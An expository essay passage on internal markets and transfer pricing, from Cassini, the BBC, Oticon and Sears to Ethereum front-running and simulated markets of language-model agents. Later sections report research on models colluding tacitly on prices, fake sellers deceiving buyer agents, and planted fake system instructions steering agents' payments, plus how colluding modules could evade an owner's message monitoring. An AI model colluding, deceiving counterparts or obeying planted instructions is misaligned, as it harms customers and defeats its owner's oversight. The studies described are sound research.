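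Robert Eccles interviewed more than 100 divisional and financial managers for a study published in 1985, which Baldenius and Reichelstein summarise. The managers' greatest worry about market-based prices was double marginalisation, in which the supplying division's margin makes the finished product too expensive. A manager in a chemical company complained that the supplying division wasn't seeking outside customers, because more outside sales would have lowered the market price and the transfer price with it. Discounts from the market price ranged from 5 to 40 per cent, and were apparently larger for proprietary components such as microelectronic parts. Baldenius and Reichelstein's formula predicts this pattern, since customers respond less to the price of a part with few substitutes, although the managers may have had other reasons.

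Eccles and White (1988), in *Price and authority in inter-profit center transactions*, argue that firms use both price and authority, which Coase had contrasted. Authority often settles who may trade with whom before anyone discusses a price. Head office can require a division to buy internally, and managers in one chemical company they studied said that moving to an outside supplier would be expensive anyway. Eccles and White also found that fairness matters, because a price equal to cost leaves the supplying division with no share of the profit, and its managers resent this even if the divisions trade the right quantity.

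Bradach and Eccles (1989), in *Price, Authority, and Trust*, likewise treat the three as separate controls that firms can combine, and say that firms often play price and authority off against each other. *Explaining the Swollen Middle* argues that firms mix the two because people paid for results tend to cheat and people paid to follow orders tend to shirk. Each problem grows costlier as a firm relies more on the method that causes it, so most transactions use some of both.

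It remains unclear how far to tie managers' pay to the whole firm's results. Kirby reviews two laboratory experiments with conflicting findings. When Ackelsberg and Yukl (1979) rewarded managers for the company's results instead of their division's, the managers bargained less aggressively and solved more problems together, and combined profit was slightly higher. Chalos and Haka (1990) found that combined profit fell when they based half of the reward on the company's results. Kirby suggests that hard bargaining may bring out useful information, and that a partly shared reward weakens the bargaining without producing full cooperation.

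Kirby's own case study was of a large pharmaceutical company that did not use transfer prices. It calculated the cost of each drug in development but not of each project in early research, where nobody could yet tell which compounds would become products. Kirby attributes both the looser organisation of early research and its lack of project costs to uncertainty about the projects. If that is right, firms are least likely to price work whose outcome is hardest to predict, even though local knowledge should matter most there.

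### Modules that the owner can inspect

The owner of a software system can avoid some of these problems by metering what each module uses, reading its logs and choosing what its training rewards. A module cannot report a cost of 60 credits for a draft when the meter shows 20. Metering therefore removes most padding of standard costs and most of the audits meant to catch it.

Metering shows what a module's last job cost, but a transfer price has to reflect the cost of the next one. In *MarketBench*, the models badly underestimated their own token use without any apparent motive to mislead. Marginal cost also includes the value of whatever else the processor could have been doing. If drafting a fix delays a test run, the delay is part of the draft's cost, and it changes with the queue. The owner could not learn this from the search module's code and would still have to collect information about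 the whole system's needs, through bids or a central calculation.

Inspection does not prevent double marginalisation either, because nothing in that example was hidden. Two modules that each learn to maximise their own credits would end up at a price of 60 and sales of 20, even if the owner could read every parameter. The remedy is to change the reward, for instance by crediting both modules with the joint profit. Firms find this difficult because, as Baldenius explains, trade between divisions is usually a sideline, and managers need separate incentives for the rest of their work. A module built for a single job does not have this problem. The same change would remove much of the hold-up problem and the haggling, since neither module would gain from a larger share of the profit.

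A shared reward makes it harder to use credits to decide which modules to keep. If the search and test modules both receive 1,600, their balances no longer show which to copy and which to replace. Separate accounts with prices at marginal cost can remove a module the system needs. Suppose the supplier with fixed costs of 500 is a module that occupies memory all day. At a price of 20 it loses 500 credits a period, and under the rules of Economy of Minds it would soon go bankrupt, although the system earns 1,100 with it and nothing without it. A flat fee would keep it solvent, but the owner would have to know that it was worth keeping.

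An internal price may also contain less information than a market price. *The Visible Hand, The Invisible Hand and Efficiency* (Goldman and Gorton, 2000) compares two separate companies with one firm that has taken over both. If the managers of the separate companies don't agree on a price, there is no sale and no money to pay them. They therefore have to agree, and the price they reach can reveal how well each has worked. In the single firm, head office would go ahead with production even without an agreement, because it would still make a profit. Its threat to withhold the managers' pay is therefore not credible, and it learns nothing from the prices they report.

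This difficulty comes from the owner's interests, so inspecting the modules would not remove it. The owner of a software system could write the threat into its code, so that no draft passes to the test module until both modules agree on a price. A program would enforce that rule more reliably than a head office with customers waiting. But the owner would then lose some useful drafts when the modules fail to agree, like the part that cost 40, was worth 60 and was never transferred.

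## Internal markets at Cassini, the BBC, Oticon and Sears

Transfer prices usually govern trades that head office has already arranged. Some organisations have gone further and let their parts choose trading partners, compete for the same work or exchange the resources they hold. Cassini, a spacecraft that NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997, is the closest human parallel to software modules sharing one machine. Each of its scientific instruments had its own team, and the instruments had to share limited mass, power, data rate and budget.

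### Trading kilograms for watts

On most spacecraft, one manager divides these resources among the teams. Wessen and Porter (2013), in *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad*, explain that teams expect to get less than they request, so they request more than they need. The manager can't tell which requests are inflated and tends to cut all requests equally. An unhappy team can appeal to someone more senior, which takes some time and a few slides and leaves the team no worse off if it fails.

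The manager also keeps a reserve for late problems. Robin Hanson (1999), an economist who ran the Cassini market as a doctoral student at Caltech, recalled in a message to a mailing list that teams usually get the reserve by showing how desperate they are, so they have little reason to manage their resources well. Dennis Matson, Cassini's project scientist, writes in *Cassini Free Market Resource Allocation* (2010) that teams that run out early find the reserve full, while teams that struggle on with what they have may find it empty, and that any team with a surplus has reason to hide it.

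The project asked economists at Caltech for help. Ledyard, Porter and Rangel (1994), in *Using computerized exchange systems to solve an allocation problem in project management*, observe that the manager needs facts that only the teams know, and that the teams have reasons to misstate them. They showed in laboratory experiments that different trading rules produce different results. Cassini then adopted a computerised exchange, which worked as follows:

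1. The project negotiated a delivery contract with the lead scientist of each team, and experts checked that the team could meet it.
2. Management gave the whole reserve, about 15 per cent, to the teams. Each team's share consisted of kilograms, watts, data rate and an amount of money for each financial year.
3. A team that wanted more of one resource posted an offer of another in exchange. If nobody accepted, it could offer more or ask for less.
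4. Three senior managers could veto a trade, but nobody could appeal against a completed one.
5. Any team that delivered on time and within its limits was certain to have its instrument on board.

According to NASA's *Automated Pollution Control*, the instrument manager no longer needed to know what each instrument required, because the teams revealed their needs by trading. A market for pollution credits in Southern California later used the same method.

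Some trades needed three teams. Suppose the camera team has 2 kilograms to spare and needs 3 watts. The radar team needs 2 kilograms and has $100,000 to spare, and the dust-detector team has 3 spare watts and needs money. No two of them can make a deal, because none has what its supplier needs. All three benefit if the camera team gives mass to the radar team, the radar team pays the dust-detector team, and the dust-detector team gives power to the camera team. Matson mentions a broker and software that helped arrange such chains. Teams could also earn interest by lending money they did not need in the current year.

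Wessen and Porter report that the cost of Cassini's instruments stayed within 1 per cent of the first estimates and that their total mass ended up 7 per cent below what the teams had proposed. *On Coming In Under Budget and On Performance* (Kosmann, 2017) compares Cassini's cost growth of 0.9 per cent with that of 26 sets of instruments for NASA science missions, which cost an average of 73.77 per cent more than their initial allocation. *Optimization of Space System Development Resources* cites a NASA study which found that eight missions from the 1980s exceeded their mass allocations by an average of 24 per cent. Terra, an Earth-observing satellite whose instrument teams also bartered, had almost no growth in cost or mass.

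Part of the difference in cost may come from the baseline. Cassini's teams received the reserve at the start, so their initial allocation probably included it, while other missions' allocations may not have. But even if the other missions had started with 15 per cent more, their average overrun would still have been about 51 per cent. The fall in mass is harder to interpret, because teams that expected a cut had reason to propose more mass than they needed, and some of the saving may have been padding.

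Trading was also only one of the changes. The teams knew that no reserve was left to ask for, and that their instruments would fly if they kept to their contracts. These two commitments might have controlled costs without any trading, and the results from Cassini and Terra do not separate their effect from that of the exchange. Kosmann's computer simulation doesn't settle the question either. It predicted an average cost change of −3.4 per cent over 300 imaginary sets of instruments, but he had checked it only against Cassini.

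Cassini suited a market unusually well. The teams could measure the mass, power, data rate and money they traded. Spare mass and power would be worthless after launch, so teams had reason to trade them before then. They also had a direct use for what they bought, so nobody had to make them value the owner's credits. Teams could not trade reliability, however, and a team could in principle have saved mass by building a more fragile instrument. Guikema (2007) later proposed making the risk of failure a tradable resource too.

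### Billing for library tapes at the BBC

The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) gets most of its money from a licence fee on households with a television. John Birt, who became its director-general in 1992, wanted to replace what he called a "sprawling command economy", according to David Edgar's *What are we telling the nation* in the London Review of Books. In April 1993 he introduced an internal market called Producer Choice. Programme makers had to pay BBC departments for services such as studios, editing and camera crews, and could compare the departments' charges with those of outside companies.

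Deakin, Lourenço and Pratten (2008), in *No 'Third Way' for Economic Organization?*, explain that Birt's managers wanted to know what programmes really cost, including overheads such as buildings and ageing equipment, and how the BBC compared with outside suppliers. The BBC also had a political reason to measure costs. Wegg-Prosser (1998), in *BBC producer choice and the management of organisational change*, writes that the new cost measures helped it renew its ten-year charter in 1996.

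The departments had to cover heavy corporate overheads in their charges, and at first they could do little work for outside customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a studio costs £300,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it, plus £2,000 for each day of filming. If producers book 100 days, the studio has to charge £5,000 a day to cover its full cost, while an outside studio charges £4,000. A producer who needs 25 days saves £25,000 by going outside. The BBC pays the outside studio £100,000 but saves only £50,000 in its own, so it loses £50,000. Its studio then has to charge £6,000 a day for the remaining 75 days, which drives away more producers. Under Hirshleifer's rule, the studio would have charged £2,000 a day and kept its customers.

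Billing also took staff time. The BBC's libraries billed producers for each of their roughly 400,000 requests a year for film clips, recordings and printed material, according to *BBC libraries drop internal market*, by the broadcasting union BECTU. If each bill took five minutes to handle, the work would have occupied about 20 people full-time. Greg Dyke, who became director-general in 2000, replaced the bills with a single annual payment from programme departments. Lending a tape already on the shelf costs very little, so the old charges had probably discouraged producers from using material the BBC already had.

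In 1996 Birt extended the market to the programmes themselves. One directorate, Broadcast, received the licence fee and commissioned programmes, while another, Production, made them. Production had no income of its own and could not sell to other broadcasters, but Broadcast could buy from independent companies. Production was therefore much like a module with only one buyer. A former manager told Deakin and colleagues that commissioners behaved as if buying on a spot market, where each deal stands alone, and only later learned to build lasting relationships with suppliers. The head of Broadcast recalled that other parts of the BBC tried to claw back what they could, which "wasted much energy and time on all sides".

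Management kept changing the rules. In 1997 it guaranteed its own producers 60 per cent of programme spending on its two main channels. The law already reserved 25 per cent of programme-making for independents, so only about 15 per cent was left open to competition. Dyke then abolished the Broadcast directorate and broke up Production. In 2004 his successor, Mark Thompson, announced that independents and in-house producers would compete for a further 25 per cent. Thirteen years after Producer Choice began, Netribution's *BBC Axes Birt's "Producer Choice" Internal Market* reported that Thompson seemed to be ending it.

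Deakin and colleagues conducted more than fifty interviews across British broadcasting between 1996 and 2004. They conclude that the internal market made BBC staff more aware of costs, but also increased bureaucracy and gained a reputation for inhibiting innovation. The BBC may also have lost some of its staff's dedication to public broadcasting, which a personnel manager had earlier described as "an increment you don't pay for". An employee representative said that after the reforms it was like working for any other broadcaster.

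Interviews can't separate the effects of the internal market from those of outsourcing, which made many employees fear for their jobs. However, Wegg-Prosser (2001) writes in *Thirty Years of Managerial Change at the BBC* that few people doubt Producer Choice made the BBC's digital expansion possible, although it did not achieve everything its designers intended.

### Choosing projects at Oticon

Oticon, a Danish maker of hearing aids, used competition without internal billing. In 1991 its chief executive, Lars Kolind, abolished the departments at head office. Employees could propose projects and choose which to join, often several at once, and project leaders competed for staff. A committee of senior managers, including Kolind, approved the projects. This became known as the "spaghetti organisation". Oticon recovered from its late-1980s crisis and brought out successful products, but from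 about 1996 it returned to a more conventional structure.

Nicolai Foss's *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids* (2003) attributes the retreat to interference by management. Kolind's committee had given employees the right to run their own projects, but it could stop or redirect a project at any time. Its frequent interventions left employees much less motivated.

Foss relates this to a question the economist Oliver Williamson had asked about large firms. A firm could in principle leave its units alone and step in only when that would help, and it would then do at least as well as separate companies. But managers cannot bind themselves to step in only then, because courts, which enforce contracts between companies, will not usually enforce a manager's promise not to overrule a project team.

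Suppose extra effort on a project costs its leader 4 units, and she gains 10 if the project survives. The effort is worthwhile for her only if the chance of cancellation is below 60 per cent. Even if the committee were right every time it cancelled a project, it might raise that chance above 60 per cent, and leaders would then stop making the extra effort on good projects too.

Foss says only that the meddling "arguably" caused the change, and one company's history cannot rule out other causes. For example, people who divided their time among many projects were probably hard to coordinate. An owner of software modules has even more power to overrule them than Kolind had to overrule his staff. A module with fixed parameters will not become discouraged, but one that keeps learning might come to put less work into the kinds of task its owner often cancels.

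### Rival units at Sears

Sears, once the largest retailer in the United States, went furthest in making its parts compete with each other. The hedge-fund manager Eddie Lampert merged it with the discount chain Kmart in 2005, and in 2008 he divided the company into more than 30 units, each with its own president and profit account. Executives' bonuses depended heavily on their own unit's results.

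Mina Kimes described the results in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in 2013, largely from interviews with former executives:

- The units paid for space in Sears's advertising circulars, and a minibike ended up on the cover of one for Mother's Day.
- The appliance unit had to pay a fee to the unit that controlled Kenmore, Sears's own brand. It earned more from outside brands, so it gave them better positions in the stores.
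- Some units cut their sales staff, expecting other units' staff to serve their customers.
- No unit wanted to lower its prices to draw people into the stores, because the other units would get much of the benefit.

The Kenmore fee is a case of double marginalisation, with the added problem that the appliance unit could sell rival products instead. The other complaints concern effects that the units' accounts left out. Suppose a discount on refrigerators lowers the appliance unit's profit by 5 but raises other units' profits by 8, because it brings in shoppers who also buy elsewhere in the store. Sears would gain 3, but the appliance unit would not offer the discount because it would lose 5.

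Lampert argued that decentralised structures produce better information over time, which is close to Hayek's argument. Sears also had other problems. It spent much less than its rivals on maintaining its stores, while spending about $6 billion on share buybacks. Walmart, Home Depot and online sellers were taking its customers, and its sales had begun to fall before the reorganisation. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2018. Rivalry between units probably worsened the decline, but Kimes's interviews don't show by how much.

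### Lobbying for a share of the budget

Even when units trade with each other, someone has to set their budgets and the rules of trade. In *An Economic Approach to Influence Activities in Organizations*, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1988) study "influence activities", the things people do to sway such decisions. A manager who can decide either way attracts lobbying, which takes up the time of everyone involved. It can also lead to worse decisions, because staff slant the information they provide. But the manager can't refuse to listen, since the staff also know things the manager needs to know.

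A standard model of contests, developed by the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how large the waste can be. Suppose head office holds back a reserve of 40 units and gives each division a share in proportion to its effort on lobbying. If two divisions spend a and b, the first division's net gain is

40a / (a + b) − a.

In equilibrium, each division spends 10 units on lobbying and receives 20, the same share it would have got from an equal split. The lobbying uses up half of the reserve. With twelve divisions, each spends about 3 units, and together they use up eleven twelfths of the reserve. The model exaggerates the waste because it assumes that lobbying tells head office nothing useful. Still, it suggests that handing out the entire reserve in advance, as Cassini's managers did, may save more than it appears to, since the teams then have nothing to lobby for.

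Milgrom and Roberts suggest limiting managers' discretion where staff care a great deal about a decision and the firm cares little. Airlines, for instance, let flight attendants choose their routes in order of seniority. The airline loses little, and attendants have no reason to spend time lobbying for the flight to Paris. But managers can't depart from a fixed rule when they learn something new. Exchanges like Cassini's partly avoid this problem, because the teams can still move resources after managers have given up the power to do so.

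*Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) applies the theory to declining businesses. Managers of a shrinking unit have jobs to protect, so they lobby harder for money and against cuts than managers of a growing one. If the firm sells the unit, its managers no longer have a head office to lobby. A sale can therefore be profitable even if the buyer runs the business no better than the seller did.

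### Subsidies for weak divisions

Firms with several lines of business also have to divide investment among them, and economists call this an internal capital market. Head office may do it better than outside investors, because it knows the divisions well and can move cash from poor prospects to good ones.

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein (2000), in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, explain why the money may instead flow to weak divisions. The manager of a weak division gives up little by neglecting productive work, so she spends more time strengthening her bargaining position. The chief executive then has to give her more to keep her cooperation. His interests also differ from the shareholders', so he would rather pay her with a larger investment budget than with cash. Weak divisions therefore end up with too much capital and strong ones with too little.

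Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales (2000) reach a similar result in a different way in *The Cost of Diversity*. In their model, a strong division that would have to share its gains with a weak one may choose a less productive investment whose returns are easier to keep for itself. Head office moves money to the weaker division to make cooperation more attractive to both. Among diversified American firms from 1980 to 1993, they found that capital was more misallocated where divisions' investment opportunities differed more, and that the stock market valued those firms less.

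Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated in 1995 that diversified firms were worth 13 to 15 per cent less than comparable separate businesses would be. This gap, known as the diversification discount, may arise because firms that choose to diversify differ from those that don't, rather than because internal capital markets do harm. Suppose a typical business in an industry is worth 100, and a firm worth 100 pays 80 for a struggling business worth 80. The combined firm is worth 180, while two typical businesses would be worth 200, so it has a discount of 10 per cent although the purchase has destroyed no value.

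Later studies found that this kind of selection accounts for much of the discount. José Campa and Simi Kedia (2002) showed that firms that diversified already had low valuations before they did so. When they took this into account, the discount shrank or became a premium. John Graham, Michael Lemmon and Jack Wolf (2002) found that many acquired businesses had been worth less than their peers before the purchase. Belén Villalonga (2004) used more detailed records of firms' activities and found that diversified firms were worth more than comparable separate ones.

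Selection would not by itself disprove the subsidies, because a firm can misallocate capital even if something else explains its lower value. But Toni Whited (2001) found that the evidence of misallocation largely disappeared after she corrected for errors in the usual measure of investment opportunities. Scharfstein and Stein's mechanism may still operate in particular firms, but these studies make the average diversification discount a poor measure of how much that mechanism costs.

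### Fixed budgets and settled rules

The four organisations differed in how firmly they fixed their budgets and rules, and in how easily they could measure what their parts traded.

| Organisation | Budgets | What the parts traded or competed for | Changes to the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini | Fixed at the start, with no reserve | Mass, power, data rate and money, all measurable | Managers could veto trades, but completed trades were final | Costs within 1 per cent of plan |
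| BBC | Set by management, with guaranteed shares after 1997 | Services, fairly easy to measure, and programmes, hard to judge | Several major changes between 1996 and 2004 | Better cost information, more bureaucracy, largely dismantled |
| Oticon | Decided project by project | Staff and ideas, hard to measure | The committee could intervene at any time | Early success, then a more conventional structure |
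| Sears | Separate profit accounts | Advertising space and brand fees, easy to measure, and shared customers, hard to assign | Lampert controlled the structure | Conflict between units, then bankruptcy |

Cassini had the firmest budgets and rules, and the best results. But its instrument development took only about four years, and many of the scientists would later have to cooperate in using the spacecraft. A company that fixed its divisions' budgets for ten years would underfund the ones that grew. At most, the comparison suggests that a market works better if its rules last as long as the work people plan under them. BBC producers, for example, could hardly plan a series when the commissioning system might change before they finished making it.

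Sears is evidence that clear measurement is not enough if it leaves out important effects. Its accounts recorded each unit's profit but not the customers it brought in for other units. The Cassini teams had less opportunity to cause such unrecorded harm, because the camera team could no longer use a kilogram it had sold, and managers could veto any trade that endangered the spacecraft.

Google's auctions for cluster capacity also dealt in measurable goods, but Google still had to discourage its teams from hoarding them. On Cassini, nobody could hoard the traded resources for long, because spare mass and power lost their value at launch. An owner of software modules could imitate this by giving each module a fixed allowance for one job and cancelling whatever remains at the end. The modules would then have a reason to sell spare capacity early, but a module that found no buyer would lose nothing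 by wasting its allowance.

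## Collusion, deception and rent extraction among software bidders

Cassini's managers could only promise to leave completed trades alone, whereas a program can make trades impossible to reverse. Miller and Drexler expected that if code enforced the rules, objects could gain only by offering something in return. Public blockchains have tried this on a large scale. A blockchain is a record of ownership that many independent computers keep in agreement. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs. Its users pay for each computing step, and nobody can move an asset without its owner's authorisation.

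### Profit from the order of transactions

Ethereum's code protects ownership, but validators, the computers that take turns extending its record, choose the order in which transactions take effect. Transactions traditionally wait in a public list, the mempool, until a validator puts them into a block. Ethereum's documentation page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* defines MEV as the most value, beyond the normal rewards and fees, that anyone can extract by including, excluding or reordering transactions.

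In a sandwich attack, a trading bot places one transaction just before a victim's and another just after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an exchange program holds 120 tokens and $12,000. It prices trades so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays at 1,440,000. A user wants to spend $3,600 and will accept any result of at least 20 tokens. Without interference, the exchange would end up with $15,600 and 92.3 tokens, and the user would get 27.7. A bot that sees the waiting order can do the following:

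1. The bot buys first, spending $2,400. The exchange now holds $14,400 and 100 tokens, and the bot has 20.
2. The user's order goes through at the worse price. The exchange holds $18,000 and 80 tokens, and the user gets 20.
3. The bot sells its 20 tokens. The exchange returns to $14,400 and 100 tokens, and the bot receives $3,600.

The bot has made $1,200 before fees, and the user has 7.7 fewer tokens. The user had agreed to accept as few as 20 tokens and every trade followed the exchange's formula, so nobody stole anything. A higher minimum would have limited the loss, but it would also make the order fail whenever the price moved for ordinary reasons.

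Real losses are usually a smaller share of the trade. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, an article on the forum of the research company Flashbots, describes a user who exchanged $625 for ether, Ethereum's currency, in March 2026. The user received about 2 per cent less ether than the market price would have given, a loss of $13.

Some extraction is useful. In their survey *SoK*, Mancino and Sevim (2026) point out that arbitrage, which profits from price differences between exchanges, also brings those prices closer together.

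### Totals and countermeasures

Estimates of the total rent extracted cover different strategies and periods, so they can't be combined into one figure. Mancino and Sevim cite about $675 million from arbitrage and sandwich attacks on Ethereum before September 2022. Between August 2023 and March 2025, 19 traders made $233.8 million from price differences between Ethereum and conventional exchanges. Such figures are often lower bounds because researchers miss some strategies.

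Public dashboards can instead overstate profits. In March 2026, one displayed $4.75 million in sandwich profits over 30 days. According to the Flashbots article *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, three attacks made up 99 per cent of this because the dashboard had valued nearly worthless tokens at absurd prices. Without them, the bots kept only about $50,000 after paying $1.4 million in fees and tips. Users lost roughly $1.3 million. Competition between the bots therefore transferred almost all of their gains to the network and to those who control the order of transactions. Flashbots has an interest in showing that trading can be safe because it runs a service that protects traders, but the article includes a detailed analysis of the three cases.

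The main countermeasure is to send transactions privately to the firms that assemble blocks. According to the same article, 85 per cent of trades on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, and 95 per cent of their volume, were sent this way. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, confirmed 123,030 victims of sandwich attacks among public transactions in November and December 2024, and 3,126 among private ones. Attacks hit about one public trade in 30 and one private trade in 2,800. Their checks discarded most of the private cases that a data service had flagged, but including them all would raise the private rate only to about one in 440. Private traders may also be more experienced, so the channel probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A single bot carried out about 65 per cent of the private attacks, which Mancino and Rezzoli take as a sign of a possible leak or collusion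 inside the private channels.

Ethereum also changed who orders transactions. Since September 2022, most validators have auctioned the right to assemble each block to specialist builders. A study cited by Mancino and Sevim found that this brought validators about 90 per cent of the profits. But another study found that two builders produced over 85 per cent of all blocks. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) likewise notes that separating these roles makes the market more explicit but concentrates power in builders and private channels.

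Some networks that run on top of Ethereum have no public waiting list for transactions, and ordinary sandwich attacks don't occur there. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) explains that bots on these networks instead submit cheap transactions that look for a profit as they run. Mancino and Sevim report that on Base and Optimism, two of these networks, such speculative programs used over half of the computation in early 2025 and paid less than a quarter of the fees. On Solana, another blockchain, operators have blacklisted validators that took part in sandwich attacks. One objection, reported in Blockworks' *Solana should reintroduce a public mempool, researcher says*, is that these validators can return as new ones.

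If the exchange instead collected the three orders in the example and executed them all at one price, the bot would buy and sell at the same price and gain nothing. However, everyone would have to wait for the batch to close.

### Learning not to compete

Sandwich attacks depend on a weakness in the rules, but collusion needs only rivals who meet repeatedly. Suppose two test modules each value a drafted fix at 8 credits, and would normally bid each other up to 8 in a first-price auction. If both bid 6 and take turns to win, each gains 2 credits in every second auction. A module that bids slightly over 6 out of turn gains almost 2 at once, but its rival may then return to bidding 8 for good. If a credit in the next auction is worth δ credits now, keeping to the arrangement is at least as profitable as breaking it when

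2δ + 2δ³ + 2δ⁵ + … ≥ 2, which holds when δ is at least 0.62.

The threshold is the same for any margin. The short-sighted modules in Chang and colleagues' theorem would never collude in this way.

For a single owner, the 2 credits are only a transfer between modules. The harm occurs earlier in the chain, where a price of 6 leaves the search module too little to outbid the patch module, as happened when the test module had only a weaker rival. The test modules then have no drafts to buy until they raise their bids above 7.

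Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed that programs can learn to collude without communicating. Their programs estimated the long-run profit from each price in each situation, and usually chose the price with the highest estimate. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and to answer a rival's price cut with a temporary price war before gradually raising prices again. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models setting prices also charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions changed how much they charged.

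*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites these experiments together with evidence from real markets. It also describes research that attributes the high prices to too little exploration, in which programs stop trying lower prices before they have learned what those prices would earn. An owner could correct that error with more experimentation during training, but this would not remove the incentive to keep prices high if rivals would retaliate against a cut.

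Later work gives mixed evidence on collusion. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models colluded tacitly in repeated auctions. Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which competing models formed price cartels, and a study showing that the design of a pricing program alone can lead to either competitive or monopoly prices. Their own simulation produced the opposite of collusion.

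### Price wars in Agent Bazaar

Karten and colleagues had five firms, each run by a language model, sell the same product for 365 simulated days. About 30 customers arrived each day, compared a few firms and bought from the cheapest. Each unit cost the firm $1. Each firm started with $500 and paid $2 a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5 per cent of its cash. A firm left the market permanently when its cash fell below zero. The table gives the results of three runs for each model, with customers comparing three firms.

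| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average final price, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling below cost, and the survivors then raised their prices. GPT's firms followed a similar pattern. But a firm that priced according to the simplest textbook theory, in which competition drives the price down to unit cost, would also have failed in this simulation. Selling at exactly $1, it would go bankrupt in about seven weeks because of the overheads and tax. The supplying division with fixed costs of 500 likewise could not cover them with a transfer price equal to marginal cost.

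Giving customers more information made matters worse. When customers compared all five firms, over 65 per cent of firms went bankrupt, even if every firm had instructions to keep its price above cost and not follow rivals' price cuts.

Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained a small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, partly by rewarding it for the health of the market. The share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 per cent, and the survival rate of competitors without the training rose from zero to 68 per cent. However, the price settled near $2, twice the unit cost. To a customer, firms that refuse to match a price cut and keep charging that much look much like a cartel. The researchers' overall score ranks the trained model above 19 others, but it covers only survival, steady prices, resistance to fraud and profit, and leaves out what customers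 pay.

### False sellers and planted instructions

In Agent Bazaar's other market, language models acted as twelve sellers and twelve buyers of used cars. One dishonest operator controlled three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars, worth $5,000 each, as better ones. A buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000. Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, but when one of the operator's identities fell below 30 per cent approval, it returned under a new name with an approval rating of 80 per cent.

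The buyers resisted fairly well. When nine of the twelve sellers were false, the operator took only 10 to 17 per cent of the revenue. Lost trade was the larger harm, since buyers made about 6 bids per round, compared with 10 when three sellers were false. Instructions to check prices and reputations cut the operator's share by about 30 per cent in one setting. The trained buyer recognised 92 per cent of false sellers, up from 88, but it bought from honest ones only 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

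The 80 per cent starting approval made changing names profitable. Miller and Drexler's bond for newcomers would make each new name expensive, though it would also discourage honest newcomers. Warranties are another possible remedy. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) reports that adding them to a reputation system brought sellers' deception close to zero under two kinds of financial pressure, but that during price wars deception was about as high as with reputation alone.

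In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied buyers' agents in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or building services, with features such as parking, and gained nothing from an order that lacked any of them. When a perfect search supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With ordinary search, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 led to worse choices, reducing customers' total gains by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

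All the models favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never taking the third. As on a blockchain, this makes early arrival valuable in itself, and businesses would gain more by answering faster than by improving their food.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, and others included fake system instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. When given the fake instructions, GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent every payment to the dishonest business. Newer models may resist better, but a system that uses small models to save money would still be vulnerable.

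### What a single owner could prevent

An owner who sees every message and sets every budget has powers that no public market has, such as replacing free bargaining with a fixed procedure. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, simulated language models arranging matches, such as workers with jobs, and found that centralized procedures generally gave more stable and efficient results than open negotiation. The models also reported their preferences honestly more often than people in comparable experiments. But procedures that always make honesty the best strategy did not always produce more honesty than procedures that don't, so an owner would have to test the rules on its own modules.

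A single owner can limit the test module's market power by copying it, which takes some memory and processor time. Copying avoids the lone buyers that caused bankruptcies in Gemp and colleagues' translation network. If the module is good because it has already worked on the project, the owner must also copy what it has learned. The owner cannot copy a model that belongs to another company. The generalist in Economy of Minds failed to take over, but it ran on the same model as its rivals, so its failure offers little reassurance about a module whose model its rivals lack.

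Modules can collude without sending messages, so the owner cannot catch all collusion by reading their messages. Two bids of 6 look the same whether the test modules are colluding or honestly value the draft at 6. To tell the difference, the owner needs its own estimate of the draft's value, and an owner with good estimates for everything would hardly need an auction. The owner can make collusion harder by hiding past bids and training the modules on one auction at a time. But the modules then lose price information and have no reason to save credits for busy periods, which was the advantage of Lai's market. Copying modules to limit market power may also make collusion easier. Hadfield and Koh cite theoretical work in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate even if they meet only once, and identical copies may be able to predict each other almost as well.

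False identities are the easiest of these problems to prevent, because the owner starts every process. If modules can create others, the owner can require them to fund the new modules from their own budgets, as Spawn did. A module that splits its budget among nine identities can then buy no more than it could with one. Economy of Minds gives new agents free starting wealth, which would undo this protection if modules could create agents themselves. Strict funding also means that a useful new module without a sponsor never gets a trial.

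**Manipulation of other bidders.** The owner can prevent bidders from planting instructions in their bids by accepting only numbers. It would then lose the information in written plans, which helped Alazraki and colleagues' system choose between models. Another model could screen the text, but this would use computation on every message, and the screener might also obey a planted instruction. The tendency to favour the first offer is easier to fix, since the owner can collect the offers and show them together in random order, though this adds some delay. Modules could still use persuasive text to influence the owner's own budget decisions, much as company divisions lobby head office.

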